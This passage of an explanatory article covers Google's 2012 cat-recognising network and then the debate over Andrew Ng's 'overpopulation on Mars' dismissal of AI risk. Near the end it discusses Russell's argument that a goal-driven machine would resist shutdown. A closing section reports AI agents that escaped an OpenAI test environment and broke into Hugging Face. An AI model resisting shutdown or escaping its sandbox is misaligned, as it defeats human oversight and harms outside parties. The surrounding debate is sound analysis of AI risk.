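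Pretraining helped more on an older version of ImageNet, which had about 10,000 categories and 9 million images instead of 14 million. The network scored 16.1% without pretraining, slightly below the earlier record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it. Unlabelled images may help more when there are fewer labelled ones, but two data sets are not enough to establish that. The comparisons with earlier records are slightly inexact, because each group divided the images into training and test sets in its own way.

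A Google employee drew a different lesson in *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon from the week of the announcement. The employee predicted that the paper would matter far more in the long term than Google's self-driving cars, because it suggested that computing power had become the main limit on machine learning. For the previous twenty years, the employee wrote, a computer a million times faster would not obviously have helped. The control run fits this reading better than Dean and Ng's, although the new network differed from its predecessors in more than size.

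### Had the network invented the concept of a cat?

Dean told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", but the measurements support a weaker claim. The best cat unit was wrong about a quarter of the time on a yes-or-no question, while always answering "no" would have been wrong about 35% of the time. Anyone with the concept of a cat would do far better. But Dean added that other units probably responded to cats seen from the side. If the network's information about cats was spread over many units, one unit's accuracy understates what the network had learned.

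Later work at Google cast doubt on looking for meaning in single units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the images that made a given unit respond most strongly had something recognisable in common. But the images that drew the strongest response from a random mixture of units had just as much in common. This suggests that the meaning lies in the pattern across a whole layer, and that a "cat neuron" is no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. However, they showed this only for a network that read handwritten digits and for the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and they judged the images by eye. The cat network may have been different, because its sparsity penalty acts on individual pooling units and so gives them a special role.

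Szegedy and his co-authors used the cat network, which they called QuocNet, in a second experiment. They trained a classifier on its top layer to recognise cars, then searched for the smallest change to each picture that would make the classifier give the wrong answer. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. The classifier no longer recognised cars in pictures that still plainly showed them.

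*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) uses these results to argue that the cat network neither understood its images nor proved the existence of "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one person or thing. That is correct, though the cat unit's accuracy makes it a poor candidate for a grandmother cell anyway. Ng had also already played down the parallel with biology, telling Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy".

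Ng was also more cautious than Dean about the method. He said it would be fantastic if running current algorithms at a larger scale were enough, but "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". GPU experiments by Coates and colleagues the next year supported his doubt about this particular algorithm. Their smaller network scored 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats, similar to the original results, so the original finding was not a fluke. But their larger network did worse on both, with 74.5% and 69.4%, and also did worse on faces.

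### Labelled data wins, then unlabelled data returns

The more important result of 2012 came from Toronto a few months later, when Hinton and his two students won the annual ImageNet contest, which used 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from their entry's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, describes a network with 60 million parameters, which they trained in five to six days on two GPUs. They used no unsupervised pretraining, though they expected that it would help.

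The Toronto team also tested a version of its network on the ImageNet release with about 10,000 categories, which allows a fairly direct comparison with Google's cat network. The Toronto network was right 32.6% of the time, against 19.2% for Google's. Another group's method had already beaten Google's record, with 21.9%. The Toronto network used about one seventeenth as many parameters as the cat network and a tiny fraction of the hardware. Much of this reduction came from reusing the same filters across positions in an image, a technique called convolution that the cat network did not use.

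Ng had some part in this success too, though not through the cat paper. Several people had suggested GPUs to Hinton, but he said in MBT Magazine's *AI Visionary Teaches Humans to Teach Computers* that the work of Ng's team "was what convinced me". He presumably meant Ng's group at Stanford, which had published work in 2009 on training networks with GPUs.

Within a year or two most of computer vision had switched to networks trained on labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues later wrote that the essential missing ingredient had been a labelled data set large enough to show what neural networks could do. This was nearly the opposite of the cat experiment's premise. Labelling was slow and expensive, but Fei-Fei Li and the other creators of ImageNet had paid people online to do it anyway, and for the next several years that approach worked better. Ng has since said that his team was right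 about scale but wrong about the early importance of unsupervised learning. In 2016 Dean told Fortune that unsupervised learning was still not solved to the extent that supervised learning was.

Learning from unlabelled data did succeed in the end, mostly with text. A large language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of unlabelled writing. As with the autoencoder, the right answer comes from the data itself, but the model has to predict something it has not yet seen, so it can't succeed by copying its input. The Transformer design also kept improving with scale, which the cat network had not. Researchers have also trained image networks to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Hinton's napkin argument therefore looks better now than it did in 2013, although most of these systems still need later training on human examples or judgements before they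 are useful to the public.

The team presented the cat paper in Edinburgh in June 2012 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Ten years later the paper received one of the two honourable mentions listed in ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022). The award itself went to a paper on how an attacker can corrupt a learning program by tampering with its training data.

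## Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars

Ng had expressed doubts about existing algorithms when discussing the cat network in 2012, and those doubts later became part of his case against worrying about dangerous AI. In February 2015, when he was Baidu's chief scientist, the website Fusion asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng replied that he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in hundreds of years, he said, and overcrowding and pollution might then kill some of them, but it would not be productive to work on that now. The interview is now on Splinter's website as *The case against killer robots*.

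Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years, but the danger he dismissed kept changing. At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, he spoke of "killer robots", as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he wrote of "AI evil superintelligence" and added: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" At Stanford's business school, according to Lynch (2017), he spoke of "evil AI killer robots".

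Some of these dangers were closer than others. Rahtz (2017) pointed out in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* that automated sentry guns already stood on the border between North and South Korea. Ng presumably meant robots that turn on people of their own accord. But the researchers he was answering mostly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could be dangerous without being evil or having a body. Talking about evil robots made their concern easier to dismiss.

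### The four claims

Ng's remarks contain four separate claims:

1. There is no realistic path from current AI to a system that threatens humanity.
2. Such a system may be hundreds or thousands of years away.
3. Nobody can usefully work on the danger now.
4. Talk of the danger distracts from real problems, above all job losses.

The Mars comparison supports only the claim about useful work, and only for someone who already agrees that the danger is remote. It offers no evidence about how fast AI will progress, and it has nothing to do with jobs.

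The comparison also assumes that the two problems would develop in similar ways. Overpopulation on Mars would build up over generations, so the colonists would see it coming and could still act after it had begun. People who worry about AI fear that it could become dangerous quickly and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. In 2015, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI risk, made a related objection under OphilaDros's post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). The commenter argued that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other events had happened. The two sides disagree about whether AI risk is that kind of problem.

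### The path and the timescale

Ng had some good evidence that AI was still far from human ability. He told Fusion that programs for translating English into Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. On Quora he added that nearly all the value of deep learning came from labelled data, which was in limited supply.

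These limits did not last as long as his timescale implied. Large language models got around the shortage of labels by learning mostly from unlabelled text, using the Transformer, which appeared only two years after the Fusion interview. Ng still thinks AI falls short of people. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a digest of an interview with him, gives as one of his examples that a person can learn to drive in an unfamiliar environment with minutes of practice.

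But an AI may not need to match people at everything to be dangerous, as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet survive only because humans allow it.

Ng's timescale was the weakest part of his argument. When the Fusion interviewer asked whether sentient AI might exist in 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer noted that he had not answered. He later said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he did not know. On Quora he wrote that nobody in the field could tell when the next big advance would come. If so, nobody can rule one out in the next 20 years. A LessWrong commenter described this as the position of the Machine Intelligence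 Research Institute, which studies AI risk: because the timing is uncertain, people should not be confident they have all the time they need.

### Whether early work is useful

Russell's article replies to Ng by name. If a danger is $T$ years away and preparing for it takes $P$ years, work has to start within $T-P$ years. Russell's example is an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, 50 years after he was writing. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, and since nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take, it would be sensible to start immediately.

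This objection depends on how far away dangerous AI is and how long preparation would take. If dangerous AI were 300 years away and preparation took 50, people could safely wait 250 years. But Russell's argument did not require the danger to be close. In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, he estimated that superintelligence was about 80 years away, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. If preparation took 50 years, it would have to begin within 30.

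Ng's best answer is that an asteroid is a well-understood problem. Astronomers can measure its path and engineers know roughly what they would have to build, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like. Ng told Fusion, "I don't know how to productively work on that", and one LessWrong commenter defended the statement as accurate even for someone who had looked into the issue.

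Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared the state of AI to that of nuclear weapons in 1925, when their danger would have been hard to explain. His comparison, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* from October 2015, supports both sides. The first bombs fell only 20 years after 1925, so a danger that sounds fanciful can become real within a career. But physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or nuclear fission until 1938, and it is hard to see what useful work on nuclear safety anyone could have done in 1925.

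*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five practical research problems, including how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid, and how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its own success. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain. Researchers could study these problems in existing systems, without knowing how a superintelligence would work. This is the best reason to reject Ng's claim that early work would be unproductive.

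Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He instead compared the situation to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

That example is loaded too, since colonists without air would die at once. Ng could reply that small crews would go first and solve the problem long before billions followed. A sceptic on LessWrong similarly argued that fire burned people, yet nobody had to prove it safe before using it. Another user answered that fire does not improve itself, and that such caution would make sense on a planet covered in dry forest. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause small, survivable failures first, and whether people can learn enough from them to prevent a large one.

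### Evil, sentience and badly chosen goals

Ng told Fusion that most of the people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to sentience or consciousness. At Stanford he again treated sentience as a precondition for AI becoming dangerous. Tegmark and Russell think AI could do great harm without it. Tegmark asked his interviewer to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the area about to be flooded. The ants would drown, though nobody hated them, because their goals conflicted with those of someone more powerful.

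Russell explains how a badly chosen goal could make a machine hard to stop. A sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, even if it had no desire to live, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. He also argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily give it better goals, just as making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse certain addresses.

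This is a good objection to the word "evil", but it does not defeat Ng's whole argument. He could accept that bad goals are the problem and still argue that such a machine is a long way off, or that people could control it. He took roughly this position in 2023.

### Job losses

In all these early versions, Ng said that job losses were the more serious problem. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. At Stanford he said that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the issue.

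But people can worry about both, and in 2016 Ng said he did not object to committees studying killer robots, as long as he didn't have to join one. Rahtz thought automation would probably replace workers gradually, and that unemployment was already getting plenty of attention. He was more worried that treating AI risk as a silly subject would keep talented people out of a field that was already short of them.

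Ng has since become much less worried about jobs. According to The AI Wire, he now rejects the idea of a "job apocalypse". He argues that AI can do perhaps 30–40% of many jobs, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. He still calls talk of extinction a distraction, but now mainly from harms other than job losses.

### Ng's views since 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by Hinton among others, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Ng responded that he didn't get it, as Fox Business reported in *Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk' of human extinction*. He then sought out worried people and asked them how extinction could happen. Their answers did not convince him, and that October he published a letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, saying the claims were scaring young people away from the field.

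Ng made his fullest case in December 2023, at a US Senate forum where Russell also submitted a statement. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he no longer relied on evil or sentient machines. His example was an AI that someone asks to cut carbon emissions and that decides to do so by wiping out humanity. He estimated the chance of extinction over 100 years by multiplying three probabilities:

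- a leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
- other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- it gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

The result is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was vanishingly small. Writing out the steps improved on the Mars comparison because critics can dispute each number. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one system goes wrong because of a flaw in how everyone trains AI, its rivals may well have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be far above 1 in 100. With probabilities of 10%, 50% and 10%, the result would be 1 in 200,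 which is 50,000 times his estimate. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control.

Ng and Russell disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Ng told the senators that he couldn't prove AI won't kill everyone, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't attract murderous aliens. Russell had complained that sceptics never explained why superintelligent AI would stay under human control. Ng's comparison works for dangers that nobody has reason to expect, but companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, so it seems fair to ask them how they will control it.

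Ng also accused large technology companies of spreading fear to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. Musk replied that the danger came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Hinton said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. Some companies may well exaggerate for gain, but their motives don't determine whether the danger is real, and Ng also has a stake as an investor in AI start-ups. Russell, by contrast, said in February 2026 that he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm" but could not do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them, according to Fortune (2026).

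Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He told the Senate forum that a large electric motor can do more damage than a small one, but that it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047 on much the same grounds. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

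Ng shifted his position somewhat in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. In his letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), he called this "a legitimate risk" and supported a White House order under which companies can voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government. He had already warned in 2023 that a hostile state might use AI to attack a poorly defended bank, but now he was backing a measure aimed at the models themselves. He still described human extinction as a science-fiction narrative in the same letter.

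He repeated that view in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a public warning. The post drew well over 100 million views and introduced many people to AI researchers' estimates of the odds of catastrophe, often 10% or 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Even 10% is a million times Ng's illustrative figure for extinction. Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. But Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) found that people had imitated the post rather than coordinated a campaign.

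### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn, 2026). Explaining this does not require assuming that the agents were sentient or evil, which fits Tegmark's and Russell's view of the danger. But a break-in is far less severe than extinction, so the incident does not show that Ng is wrong about the risk of extinction.

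Ng regards the break-in as an engineering problem, according to RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), a Russian state media report on his October interview with The Economist. He expects AI to become safer as developers find and fix faults, as commercial aviation did. This argument is stronger than the Mars comparison because Ng accepts that there is useful safety work to do now. But aviation could learn from crashes because each one left most people unharmed. Regulators also test new aircraft before they carry passengers.

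The incident also poses a problem for Ng's approach to regulation. In his Senate statement, he classed a system still being tested in a company's data centre as technology, which becomes an application only when engineers build it into a product. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they escaped, so rules covering only finished applications would not have applied to them.
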